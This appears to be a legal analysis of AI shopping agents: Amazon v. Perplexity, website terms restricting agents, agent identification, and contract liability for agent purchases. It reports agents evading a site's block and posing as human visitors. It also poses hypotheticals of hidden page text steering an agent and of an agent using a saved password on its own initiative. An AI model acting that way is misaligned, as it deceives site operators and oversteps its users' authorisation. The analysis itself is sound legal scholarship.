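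Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's argument that trespass by "code rather than a lockpick" was still unlawful. Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying and saw the suit as an attempt to suppress a rival product that weakened Amazon's advertising and its efforts to sell customers more.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant while the case is pending. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Power Ventures* and found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had kept entering Amazon's systems without authorisation after receiving the letter. The customers' permission did not substitute for Amazon's. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents to reach Amazon's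 protected systems and ordered it to destroy the data its agents had obtained there. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that she refused to suspend the order during an appeal but gave Perplexity seven days to ask the higher court to do so. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold, and it never took effect.

### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

At the hearing in June, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction under a statute that long predates AI agents, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. On 4 August, the three-judge panel vacated the injunction in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith.

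The panel took its meaning of "access" from *Van Buren*, where the Supreme Court described it as entering a computer system or a particular part of one. Perplexity's servers had not entered Amazon's because the two never communicated directly. The remaining question was whether Perplexity had entered Amazon's servers through the Assistant.

The panel rejected this because the statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. It reasoned that "whoever" means a person, and that the Assistant, however advanced, is a tool. The user therefore accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the panel concluded that these activities "by themselves" did not amount to gaining entry (quoted in Wilson Sonsini, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026).

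*Power Ventures* did not change the result, since the court there had mostly analysed authorisation and had assumed that Power accessed Facebook. Power's own systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. *BrandTotal* was closer. It was still not a perfect match, because the Assistant clicks and types, while the UpVoice extension only collected data.

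The panel supported its reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule also applies in civil CFAA suits because the same words govern prosecutions. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon through its customers' browsers, those customers might be criminally liable for helping. The judges doubted that Congress had meant a law against hacking to expose ordinary shoppers to that risk.

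Amazon had also sued under California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. That statute forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission, or causing someone or something else to access it. It defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer or data processing with it. The panel held that the question is still who accesses the computer or causes the access. It again identified that person as the user, so the state claim failed too.

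A court deciding on a preliminary injunction also weighs the harm to each side and the public interest. The panel found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. It reasoned that if the Assistant chose a poor product, customers would blame the Assistant they had decided to use, and that Amazon had offered little evidence of a cybersecurity risk. Judge Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

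The opinion is narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). They left contract and tort claims open and assessed only Amazon's likelihood of success on the evidence so far.

Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August, but the Ninth Circuit refused on 10 September, leaving its ruling in place. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and describes the complaint as relying more on contract law than on hacking law. The usual deadline for asking the Supreme Court to hear the case is 9 December 2026, ninety days after the refusal.

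### Whose tool is the Assistant?

Amazon's case for liability begins with *Power Ventures*, in which Facebook sent one letter and blocked some network addresses. Amazon objected before Comet's release and several more times afterwards, and it says Perplexity defeated a barrier built specifically for Comet within a day. If Facebook's objection ended Power's authorisation, it is hard to see why Amazon's objections did not end Perplexity's. MLex (2026) reports that Amazon, in its rehearing petition, accused the panel of refusing to apply the court's own precedent and of failing to defer to the district judge's findings of fact.

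The panel answered that the question of authorisation arises only once the defendant has accessed something. That is the right reading of the statute, but the step from "the Assistant is a tool" to "the user accessed Amazon" is weak. Although a tool cannot be a defendant, it can have more than one user, and companies count as persons too. The definition of "whoever" that the panel cited, which comes from the federal firearms laws, expressly includes corporations. The wording therefore leaves open whether Perplexity was using the Assistant alongside its customer.

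Whether Perplexity entered Amazon's computers depends on what counts as entering a computer through someone else's. A locksmith who talks a caller through opening a door over the phone has not entered the house, but someone who steers a robot through the house by remote control arguably has. Comet falls between these cases because Perplexity's servers choose where to click, but the customer starts the task and her browser sends every request with her own cookie. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout. Amazon pointed out that Perplexity had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. Rijo notes that the panel did not decide between these comparisons.

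The panel's reading of the federal statute is still the better one on these facts. "Access" in *Van Buren* means entry, and the only computer that made contact with Amazon belonged to a customer whom Amazon had let in. The panel's ruling under California law is less convincing. Perplexity instructs the Assistant on what to click, and those clicks become input to Amazon's server. That is close to the California statute's definition of causing input. The customer also causes that input, but the panel's emphasis on "the person" causing the access does not explain why only one person can cause it.

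Amazon also made a policy argument that agents are powerful and make mistakes, and that website owners are both entitled and best placed to guard against the damage. The outside groups that supported Perplexity, including EFF, were more worried about how owners would use such a power. According to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of both statutes. Trade associations for retailers, news publishers and airlines also filed briefs, so the case mattered to businesses well beyond Amazon.

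The policy argument is weaker because the ruling leaves website owners with other defences. Amazon lost the use of an anti-hacking law against the company that makes the agent, but it can still block any agent it detects, and the panel noted in a footnote that Amazon may regulate its own customers' access through its terms of service.

The amended complaint could reopen the decision, which depends entirely on the finding that Perplexity's servers do not contact Amazon's directly. If Amazon proved that they do, the court would have to decide whether the access was authorised, and *Power Ventures* favours Amazon on that question. But Amazon would first have to explain why its own expert conceded that there was no direct contact.

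### When the browser runs in a data centre

OpenAI's cloud browser does not fit the Ninth Circuit's description of Comet, because it contacts the shop from a rented computer rather than the customer's. Cooley warns that if an AI company's servers communicate directly with a website, the company itself may have accessed the site. In that respect, a cloud agent's developer resembles Power more than Perplexity. The developer can probably rely on customers' permission at first, but continuing becomes risky once a shop has sent it a written objection.

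The developer could reasonably reply that a customer who directs a browser on a rented machine is doing much the same thing as one who directs a browser on her own. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman compares the Comet ruling to the *Cablevision* copyright case, about a company that let its subscribers record television on the company's equipment. The court held that the subscribers made the copies, because they had pressed the button. By that reasoning, the owner of the machine need not be the one who acts.

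Goldman also recalls a 2007 case that points the other way, in which Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce concert tickets. On Goldman's reading of somewhat unclear facts, it also relayed the brokers' requests through many of its own network addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. At some point a software provider does so much for its users that the law treats the provider as the actor, and Goldman calls that line "undefined and currently invisible".

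If courts draw the line at direct contact between servers, developers worried about liability would move the browser onto the customer's laptop, where shops find agents harder to recognise. OpenAI's cloud browser signs its requests. Comet, which runs on the user's computer, did not identify its agent, and Perplexity allegedly updated it to get around a block. Yet on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, OpenAI faces the greater CFAA risk because its browser runs in the cloud.

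The other ways agents obtain access raise fewer difficulties. When an agent uses an OAuth connector, the service has authorised at least the operations for which it issued the token. A company that gives an agent a service account has authorised the agent to use its own system. If that agent reads a salary file that its role permits but its task does not require, nobody appears to have committed computer fraud under *Van Buren*. The risk returns when a credential still works after the permission behind it has ended. A salesman who leaves the company and has his agent keep reading the customer database with a colleague's token is in much the same position as Nosal.

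### When the agent chooses the site

The Comet customer asked for something on Amazon, but suppose the administrator tells a more independent agent only that the office refrigerator is broken, then leaves for a week's holiday. The agent finds a saved password for a wholesaler she last used in 2022, logs in and places an order. The wholesaler has told the agent's developer to keep its software off the site. The administrator doesn't know this and has forgotten the account exists.

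The CFAA applies only to intentional access, and it is unclear who intended the agent to access the wholesaler's site. The administrator wanted a refrigerator and did not think about the wholesaler. The developer may not have known that this agent would go there. The agent selected the site, but in the Ninth Circuit's view it is a tool whose choices do not count as anyone's intent. A court could treat the administrator's broad instruction as covering every site the agent might need. It could also decide that a company whose system makes the important decisions is the one accessing the site. If the court rejected both arguments, the site would have been accessed without authorisation, but no person would have done so intentionally.

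The panel said that the Assistant is a tool, however advanced it "currently" is, which left room for a different answer. Cooley reads the opinion as allowing for CFAA liability where an agent has more autonomy, and Ropes & Gray question whether the distinction between tool and person will last. Autonomy makes it less convincing to say that "the user accesses the site with the agent's help." But it does not by itself show that the developer intended anything, since a company running a million agents cannot know where each one is going. A cease-and-desist letter would help a site owner show intent, because the developer would then at least know that its agents visit that site and that the owner objects.

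Intent would be easier to find if an outsider had steered the agent. For example, a seller might hide text on a product page that sends the agent into the administrator's account settings to copy her address. The seller would then have intended the agent to enter the settings, but the administrator and the developer would not have.

### What the customer risks

The Ninth Circuit decided that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, which protected Perplexity but exposed the user more to any remaining liability. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring the same claims against its own customers. This is in tension with the panel's argument from lenity, because the judges wanted to spare shoppers from prosecution as Perplexity's helpers but made them the main actors.

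A customer would still have good defences under the CFAA. She has a valid account, so she is authorised to use it, and under *Power Ventures* breaking the terms of use does not by itself violate the Act. To sue her, Amazon would also have to show that she caused at least $5,000 in loss. A prosecutor would not have to show that loss, but would have to charge her with unauthorised access to her own account.

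A personal warning makes her position a little weaker. In September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, an agent from Meta, and showed its users a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated its conditions. Most people who breach a website's terms have never read them, but a customer who reads this notice and gets around the block has been warned individually, as Power was. Even so, Amazon would be objecting to how she shops while leaving her account open, and *Van Buren* makes that a poor basis for a hacking claim. If Amazon closed her account and she had the agent use a colleague's, she would be much more exposed, because *Nosal II* involved people who used a borrowed login after the company had revoked their own access.

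### Britain and the European Union

The question that decided Amazon's case, which machine sent the request, might matter much less in Britain. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to data held in any computer, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it is. Perplexity's instructions cause the customer's computer to perform functions in order to reach pages on Amazon's server.

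A British court would have to decide whose consent counts. Under the Act, access is unauthorised when the person neither controls access of that kind nor has consent from someone who does. A customer could claim to control access to her order history, but the shop could claim to control access to everything on its servers, and the Act does not settle which claim prevails. A developer who had received a letter like Amazon's would struggle to deny knowing that the shop had refused consent. But the Act creates only criminal offences, so the shop would have to persuade a prosecutor to act or bring a private prosecution.

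The European Union's Directive 2013/40 on attacks against information systems requires member states, at a minimum, to criminalise intentional access "without right" that infringes a security measure, except in minor cases. Access is without right if neither the system's owner nor another right holder has authorised it, which again leaves it unclear whether the customer counts as a right holder. The security measure requirement would probably matter more. An agent working in a session its user opened has not broken through any security measure, but a developer might have if it rewrote its software to defeat a block, as Amazon alleges Perplexity did in August 2025. Under the directive's preamble, breaking a website's terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if that breach is all that makes the access unauthorised.

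## Can a website forbid the agents its customers send?

A website can usually forbid agents in its terms of service, and a customer who has agreed to those terms breaks a contract by sending one. The Ninth Circuit's Amazon ruling left that option open, as Ropes & Gray note, and The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* (2026) predicts that companies will rely more on contracts as a result. Enforcing the terms is harder. A site can close an account in minutes, but a lawsuit over a single purchase, such as a refrigerator, would cost far more than the site could recover, and the company that made the agent may never have agreed to the terms. Many sites therefore also use software that detects and blocks agents.

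### How a customer comes to agree

Terms of service bind a customer only if she has agreed to them, though she need not have read them. American courts nearly always enforce the terms if she pressed a button marked "I agree", but they often refuse if the site merely linked to its terms at the foot of the page. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the bookseller had cancelled a man's order and wanted to hold him to an arbitration clause in its terms. The Ninth Circuit let him sue in court because the bookseller had never asked him to agree to anything and a link at the bottom of the page was not enough notice.

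Most shops do something in between, such as printing "by placing your order you agree to our terms" near the button. The Ninth Circuit set a test for pages like these in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022). The notice must be reasonably conspicuous, which the tiny grey type in that case was not. The customer must also do something that unambiguously shows agreement, such as pressing a button that the notice says means agreement.

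Companies write their terms as if almost any action counts as agreement. Under Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), a customer who uses any Amazon service agrees for herself and her whole household. Under Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), a customer agrees by clicking "I Agree", using the service, or authorising somebody else to use it. A court need not accept this, but most account holders have at some point gone through a sign-up page or checkout that displayed a notice of the terms.

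A site's case is stronger against someone who knew the terms and kept using the site. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio queried Register.com's database of domain names every day and received the conditions of use with each answer. A federal appeals court held that Verio could not keep taking the data while denying that it had accepted the conditions. The notice that Amazon now shows to users of Meta's agent Muse could have a similar effect, because a customer who reads it and continues can hardly argue that she didn't know Amazon restricted agents.

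Terms also change after a customer signs up. Amazon emailed its customers about new conditions that took effect on 14 August 2026. According to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026), Amazon offered no way to opt out and treats continued use as acceptance. If a customer never opens the email and her agent reorders printer paper after that date, Amazon could argue that the order renewed her agreement to terms that restrict the agent.

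### What large sites require of agents

Amazon allows agents that identify themselves. It defines an agent as software that "takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone. Each request must include "Agent/[agent name]" in its user-agent string, and the agent must answer truthfully if asked whether it is human. It may not solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep software out, or disguise itself by imitating the speed of human typing. Any agent that Amazon has asked to leave must stay away, even if it behaves honestly. These rules date from May 2025 at the latest, and ConductAtlas' *Amazon Conditions of Use* (2026) shows them still in place in September 2026. Amazon has set similar rules for the software its sellers use.

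eBay starts from refusal. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, sets the old and new versions of eBay's user agreement side by side. Since February 2026 eBay has named "buy-for-me agents" and "LLM-driven bots" among the tools that nobody may use without its permission, along with any process that tries to place orders "without human review". That last phrase might suggest that an agent may fill a basket if its user checks the order herself. It probably may not, because eBay lists these only as examples of a ban on "automated means" of using the site for any purpose. The older version contained the same general ban, so eBay had arguably excluded shopping agents before it mentioned them.

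LinkedIn's November 2024 user agreement (LinkedIn, 2024) prohibits bots that send messages, add contacts, comment or otherwise use the service without authorisation. It also prohibits using another person's account, "such as sharing log-in credentials or copying cookies". A member who types her password into a cloud browser could be breaching both rules. LinkedIn has since replaced this version with one dated 3 November 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *LinkedIn User Agreement* (2026).

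Banks' terms focus more on who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* define an agent in almost the same words as Amazon's and require agents to "clearly and deterministically label all agentic traffic". They hold a customer responsible if her agent misreads her instructions or exceeds the authority she gave it. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announces new terms effective 24 November 2026. The bank accepts that customers will use outside AI tools, reserves the right to block some of them, and warns that it may treat a tool's requests as coming directly from the customer.

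Wells Fargo already has a better arrangement for human helpers. Under its May 2026 agreement, a customer can appoint a delegate, who logs in with a separate username and can either just view an account or also make specified transactions. The bank can then see who acted and remove only that person's access. Its summary of the November changes mentions no comparable arrangement for AI tools.

### Closing the account or going to court

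A site's easiest penalty is to close the account. Amazon reserves the right to terminate accounts and cancel orders "in its sole discretion", and Wells Fargo can suspend online access after a breach without any duty to restore it. Neither company has to prove a loss first. Even if no one sues the office administrator, she could lose her order history and whatever else depends on the account because an agent bought a refrigerator.

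To win damages for breach of contract, a site normally has to show what the breach cost it. If the administrator had followed the terms and ordered by hand, the shop would have made the same sale, but it might also have shown her advertisements. PPC Land reports that Amazon earned $19.8 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, and points out that an agent can finish a purchase without displaying the sponsored products. The lost advertising revenue could be serious across millions of shoppers, but for one shopper it would be tiny and hard to prove.

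A court can also order someone to stop, but usually only if money would not be an adequate remedy. In the Amazon ruling, the Ninth Circuit expressed doubts about harm and concern for consumer choice. Both would apply to any preliminary injunction, whatever the claim, so Amazon would need better evidence of harm to get one for breach of its terms.

Cases against customers may also set little public precedent. Amazon's August 2026 conditions require most disputes with customers to go to a private arbitrator after 60 days of negotiation, and the arbitrator's award has no effect on other customers' cases. PPC Land notes that if Amazon treated a customer's use of an agent as a breach, the dispute would go to arbitration, while the Perplexity case produces published opinions.

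Amazon's terms also extend to anyone who "enables" an agent to use its services, which would include the agent's developer. But a site's terms bind a developer only if the site can show that the developer agreed to them, perhaps by opening an account to test its software. JPMorgan Chase tries to establish agreement by stating that anyone who retrieves data from an account they do not own agrees to cover the bank's losses, including the cost of investigating a data breach. A court might not find that a developer agreed to this by retrieving the data.

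The site can also sue the developer for interference with contract, meaning that the developer knowingly induced customers to break their agreements with the site. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), a program called Glider played World of Warcraft for people while they were away from the keyboard, although the game's terms prohibited bots. The Ninth Circuit sent Blizzard's interference claim back for trial instead of dismissing it. A developer of shopping agents is in a comparable position once a shop has told it in writing that the shop's terms forbid customers to use them.

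### LinkedIn and Ticketmaster in court

hiQ Labs collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff were likely to leave. In its pleadings, LinkedIn (2021) confirmed that it had demanded an end to hiQ's automated access and copying. hiQ is best known for its success under the CFAA, but it had also agreed to LinkedIn's user agreement as a business with its own presence on the site. In November 2022, a federal district court held that hiQ had breached that agreement by scraping the site and by using contractors who logged in under false identities.

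hiQ still had a defence. It argued that LinkedIn employees had known about its scraping for years and that LinkedIn had waited too long to object. The court left that question for trial, and the two companies settled the next month. hiQ consented to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent order to stop scraping and destroy the data it had collected. Because they agreed on the figure, it is not a court's estimate of what scraping cost LinkedIn. The case does show that a company can be free to view a page under computer-fraud law and still have promised not to collect it.

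*Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007) is closer to the agent disputes because ticket brokers used RMG's software to buy tickets. The software requested many pages quickly and got past Ticketmaster's CAPTCHAs. Ticketmaster's home page stated that visitors who continued accepted its terms, which prohibited automated tools. The court granted a preliminary injunction after finding that Ticketmaster would probably succeed on its claims under contract law, copyright law and a federal law against circumventing technical protections. The CFAA claim did not support the injunction because Ticketmaster had not shown the required $5,000 loss. RMG later stopped defending the case, and the court entered a judgment of about $18 million against RMG.

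The copyright finding depended on Ticketmaster's terms. A browser makes a temporary copy of every page it opens, and the court reasoned that Ticketmaster permitted only visitors who followed its rules to make those copies. Amazon's conditions similarly grant a licence to use the site "subject to your compliance". But in the Glider case three years later, the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a term infringes copyright only if the term protects a right that copyright law gives the owner, such as the right to make copies, and that the ban on bots in that case did not. Copyright is therefore a weak claim against a shopping agent today, though an agent that solves CAPTCHAs could still face the circumvention claim.

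Goldman, in his comments on McCarthy's article, asks whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would now leave Ticketmaster with claims only against RMG's customers, or whether RMG's defeat suggests that Amazon should beat Perplexity on other legal theories. The second seems more likely if Amazon can establish a contract with Perplexity or show that Perplexity encouraged customers to break their own contracts with Amazon. Amazon alleged from the start that Comet breached Amazon's terms, but it first sued on only two claims, both about computer access (Ballard Spahr 2026). The harm would still be easier to see in RMG's case, because brokers with faster software took scarce tickets from people trying to buy them by hand. An agent that buys a refrigerator rarely leaves another customer without one.

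### Trespass and unfair competition

Site owners also sue for trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a site that compared auctions was sending eBay about 100,000 requests a day, roughly 1.5% of its traffic. The court ordered the site to stop, partly because eBay's servers might be impaired if other sites did the same. Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, the California Supreme Court held that the claim requires actual damage to the computer system or impairment of its functioning. A former employee had sent thousands of critical emails to Intel's staff, but the computers had worked normally.

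Under that rule, one agent loading a dozen pages is not trespassing, but a million agents checking for price cuts every minute might be. Large sites already face a huge volume of automation. Fortune (2026) quotes LinkedIn's chief product officer as saying that the company had prevented billions of automation attempts in about two months. Much of that is mass posting and has little to do with agents running errands for members, so a site would have to separate the load that agents cause from everything else.

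California's unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A company can sue under it only if it has lost money or property, and can obtain an injunction or the return of what it lost, but not ordinary damages. Amazon could argue that an agent that passes for an ordinary browser deceives it and deprives it of advertising revenue. Developers can also use the law against websites. hiQ accused LinkedIn of unfair competition for cutting off hiQ's access while working on a competing product.

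Federal copyright law may defeat some of these state claims. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a district court dismissed X's claims over scraping of public posts. X had not shown harm to its servers, and the court held that a private contract could not give X control over the copying of posts whose copyright belonged to its users. That reasoning helps companies that gather content for resale more than an agent making a purchase, because in a purchase the site's owner objects to the agent's access rather than to copying.

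### Customers who never read the terms

Few people read a site's terms before buying, but the terms usually bind them anyway. Courts can refuse to enforce a term that is both oppressive and surprising, and European consumer law makes unfair standard terms non-binding. A rule that agents must identify themselves would probably survive either test. LinkedIn and Amazon also make account holders responsible for whatever happens through their accounts, so saying that the agent chose the site would not help a customer much.

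A customer who reads the terms may still be unable to comply with them. Amazon makes her responsible for ensuring that her agent sends a particular user-agent string, but the browser's developer decides what string it sends. Perplexity chose not to identify its Assistant this way, and most of its customers would not have known how to change that.

Goldman worries that if sites put up more barriers of this kind, ordinary people will face serious legal risk if they don't check whether they are allowed to visit each service they use. An agent makes that worse, because it might visit ten shops in the time a person takes to visit one, and its user may not know which ones until the order confirmation arrives. But shops have little reason to sue people who buy from them, so the realistic risk for most customers is still losing an account.

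### Recognising agents and turning them away

A site can exclude an agent without relying on a contract if it can tell that the visitor is an agent. The mildest method is a robots.txt file, in which the site gives instructions that visiting software can ignore. Modern Retail's *The Marketplace Boom* (2025) reports that eBay added a ban on shopping agents to this file in late 2025 and set stricter rules for the part of its site that handles the shopping basket.

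The user-agent string that Amazon asks for is also self-reported. Any program can send the same string as Chrome, and a scraper can send the name of a respectable agent. Sites therefore look for other clues, such as network addresses, request rates and pointer movements. But commercial detection missed most of the agents in Wang and colleagues' decoy-site experiment, and stricter settings risk locking out people who use unusual browsers or assistive software.

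Signed identification lets a site check who operates an agent instead of relying on the agent's claim. Under Web Bot Auth, the proposed standard that OpenAI's cloud browser uses, the site checks each request's signature against the operator's published key. The signature covers the site's name and the signature's own start and expiry times, so a copied signature will fail at any other site and soon expire at the original one.

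PPC Land contrasts this with Amazon's continued reliance on strings, which a program can forge. Even so, signatures identify only agents whose developers choose to use them. The 2025 AI Agent Index, in which Leon Staufer and colleagues documented 30 prominent agents, found that only ChatGPT's agent signed its requests. Most had no documented practice of disclosing that they were AI, and at least six used browser strings and network addresses that made them resemble human visitors.

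Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves but don't promise them access, so they give developers little reason to comply. Agents might identify themselves honestly to more sites if those sites offered something in return, such as a faster interface or a commitment to refuse agents only for stated reasons.

### What happened when people gave out their bank passwords

Banks faced a version of this problem long before AI agents. From the early 2000s, budgeting services asked customers for their bank usernames and passwords, logged in as them and copied the balances from the page, which was called screen scraping. Customers liked seeing all their accounts in one place, but the banks saw thousands of logins from a few companies' servers, each using a password that would also let the company move money. In late 2015, several large American banks slowed or interrupted the services' access.

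Banks also tried to shift the risk by contract. Under one clause in Law Insider, a library of contract terms, a customer who gives a data service her login makes it her agent and is responsible for any transaction it carries out. This protected the bank but did not limit what the service could do with the login.

Access tokens did limit what a data service could do with a customer's account. JPMorgan and the software company Intuit agreed in 2017 to move customers from passwords to tokens, and other large banks followed. The customer now logs in on the bank's own page and chooses what to share. Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions*, for example, set out what information the bank would send to the other company and how the customer could end the arrangement. The data service cannot use the token to pay anyone.

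The European Union went further and required banks to open customers' payment accounts to licensed services when the customer consents. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule in October 2024 that would have given customers a similar right free of charge. Banks sued, and in October 2025 a federal court blocked enforcement while the bureau reconsidered the rule. By November, the largest data services had agreed to pay JPMorgan for access. The dispute at the big banks had by then largely shifted from the use of customers' passwords to the price of the access that replaced it.

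Shopping agents could make the same move from borrowed sessions to tokens, but the banks' experience suggests that the change would be slow and would let sites charge for access. Shopping agents would also need tokens that can spend money, whereas a budgeting service can read balances with a read-only token.

### Doubao and the Chinese apps

A similar dispute in China reached a critical point within days, without a court ruling. On 1 December 2025, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao assistant built into a ZTE phone. The assistant could read and tap the screen, so it could compare prices or send messages in other companies' apps without those companies' cooperation. ByteDance said the assistant did this only with the user's permission.

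WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, soon began logging some users out. Tencent said it had taken no special measures and that its existing security checks might have reacted to the assistant. ByteDance switched off the WeChat function on 3 December. Users also reported trouble with Alibaba's shopping and payment apps, and two days later ByteDance announced that it would limit the assistant's use in banking and payment apps, in some games and for collecting rewards.

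The phone's owner had agreed to everything the assistant did, but the app could still end her session. The companies involved were also direct competitors. In January 2026, Alibaba connected its own assistant, Qwen, to its shopping and payment apps, so customers could shop there with an agent only if it was Alibaba's.

### Who should decide

The argument for leaving the decision to customers is strongest when a site benefits from keeping them on its own pages. Amazon's advertising depends on people looking at its listings, and the company has its own agent. Morton describes how Amazon's Buy For Me feature shows products from other merchants' websites in Amazon's app and uses an agent to offer them for sale. Small businesses have complained that Amazon included their products without asking. If they are right, Amazon wants other companies' agents to get permission that it did not get from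 these merchants. If every large site could admit its own agent and exclude the rest, customers could no longer have software compare shops for them.

Website owners have better reasons to forbid agents when an agent's mistakes harm other people. LinkedIn's members have agreed to show their profiles to one another, but not to let another member's software copy them in bulk. In its case against ProAPIs, LinkedIn alleged that a single fake account could sometimes scrape hundreds of profiles, according to Bloomberg Government's *LinkedIn Battles Online Scrapers in Perpetual Struggle Over Data*. Banks have a similar concern about money. Speakers in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* said that banks built their defences around human users and now have to work out whether an agent has its owner's authority, and who bears the loss if it makes a mistake.

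Goldman sees merit on both sides because server owners need a legal right to keep out hostile visitors but will claim broader rights than they need. One approach is to treat identification and exclusion separately. A site has a good claim to know that a visitor is an agent and who operates it, because otherwise it cannot investigate a fault, or stop one agent without suspending the customer. It has a weaker claim to turn away an identified agent that does only what the customer could do by hand and harms nobody else.

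Under contract law, a shop can refuse a customer's agent if the customer has agreed to its terms, whether the aim is to protect her money or the shop's advertising. Any limit on the shop's reasons would have to come from competition law or from a right of access like the one European bank customers have.

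## Who is bound, and who pays, when an agent clicks "buy" or "agree"?

In the United States, an order that an AI agent places usually binds the person using the agent, even if she never saw the order and would have rejected it. She can sometimes cancel because of a mistake, but the special rule for electronic mistakes doesn't cover errors made by her software, just errors she makes herself, such as pressing the wrong button. Her bank probably doesn't have to refund the payment, although the governing regulation doesn't mention software acting for a customer.

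### The agent as the user's tool

Every American state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws published the model text in 1999, when a typical automated buyer was a carmaker's computer reordering parts. An AI shopping agent fits the act's definition of an "electronic agent", which is a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it.

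Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was her act, and under the official comments, her electronic agent's acts are hers. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual "was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A user therefore can't avoid being bound by an order just by showing that she never decided to place it. Under the comments, the necessary intention comes from her use of the machine.

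Under the federal E-SIGN Act (*15 USC 7001*), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't define when an action is attributable, so courts must look to other law.

The United Nations' trade-law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. According to the guide published with the text, the law covers AI systems whose output nobody can fully predict (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 7, an automated action is attributed to whomever the parties agreed on or, without an agreement, to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. To identify that person, a court may consider who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated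 and who benefited. A shopper deploys her agent and receives the goods, but the company that built the agent controls much of how it operates.

Some scholars doubt that a user intends everything an AI system does for her. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes L.H. Scholz's argument that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. UETA's drafters assumed that programs would stay within preset instructions, but they noted that AI might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

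Scholz's argument would be strong if someone told an agent to "sort out the office" and it signed a five-year lease. It is weaker when the purchase resembles what the user asked for. Contract law mostly judges agreement by what the other party could reasonably see, and a shop sees a completed checkout.

An agent that clicks "I agree" can commit its user to the shop's terms in the same way, but some laws require more than agreement. Before a company can replace certain paper disclosures with electronic ones, E-SIGN requires the consumer to consent in a way that reasonably shows she can open the electronic versions. If her agent clicks for her, the click shows only that the agent can open them. However, defective consent alone does not invalidate the contract.

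### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what she has told him. He has apparent authority if something the principal did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that he may act for her.

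Suppose the office administrator sends a human assistant to buy one printer and he orders ten. He had no actual authority to buy the other nine. The shop could still hold her to the order if she had given it reason to trust him with bulk purchases, perhaps by paying for several earlier ones. Otherwise the order doesn't bind her, and the shop has to pursue the assistant.

An AI system can't legally be an agent in the United States, because agency law requires an agent to be a person, a category that includes companies but not programs. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the summary that American courts most often consult, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. A program also has no money of its own to compensate anyone, a point PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) makes in its title.

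This can leave the administrator worse off than if she had sent the assistant. The limits on his authority protect her when he exceeds them, but a tool has no authority to exceed. A court could apply the authority rules by analogy, since UETA leaves the effect of an attributed record to the circumstances and to other law, but the Act doesn't require it to.

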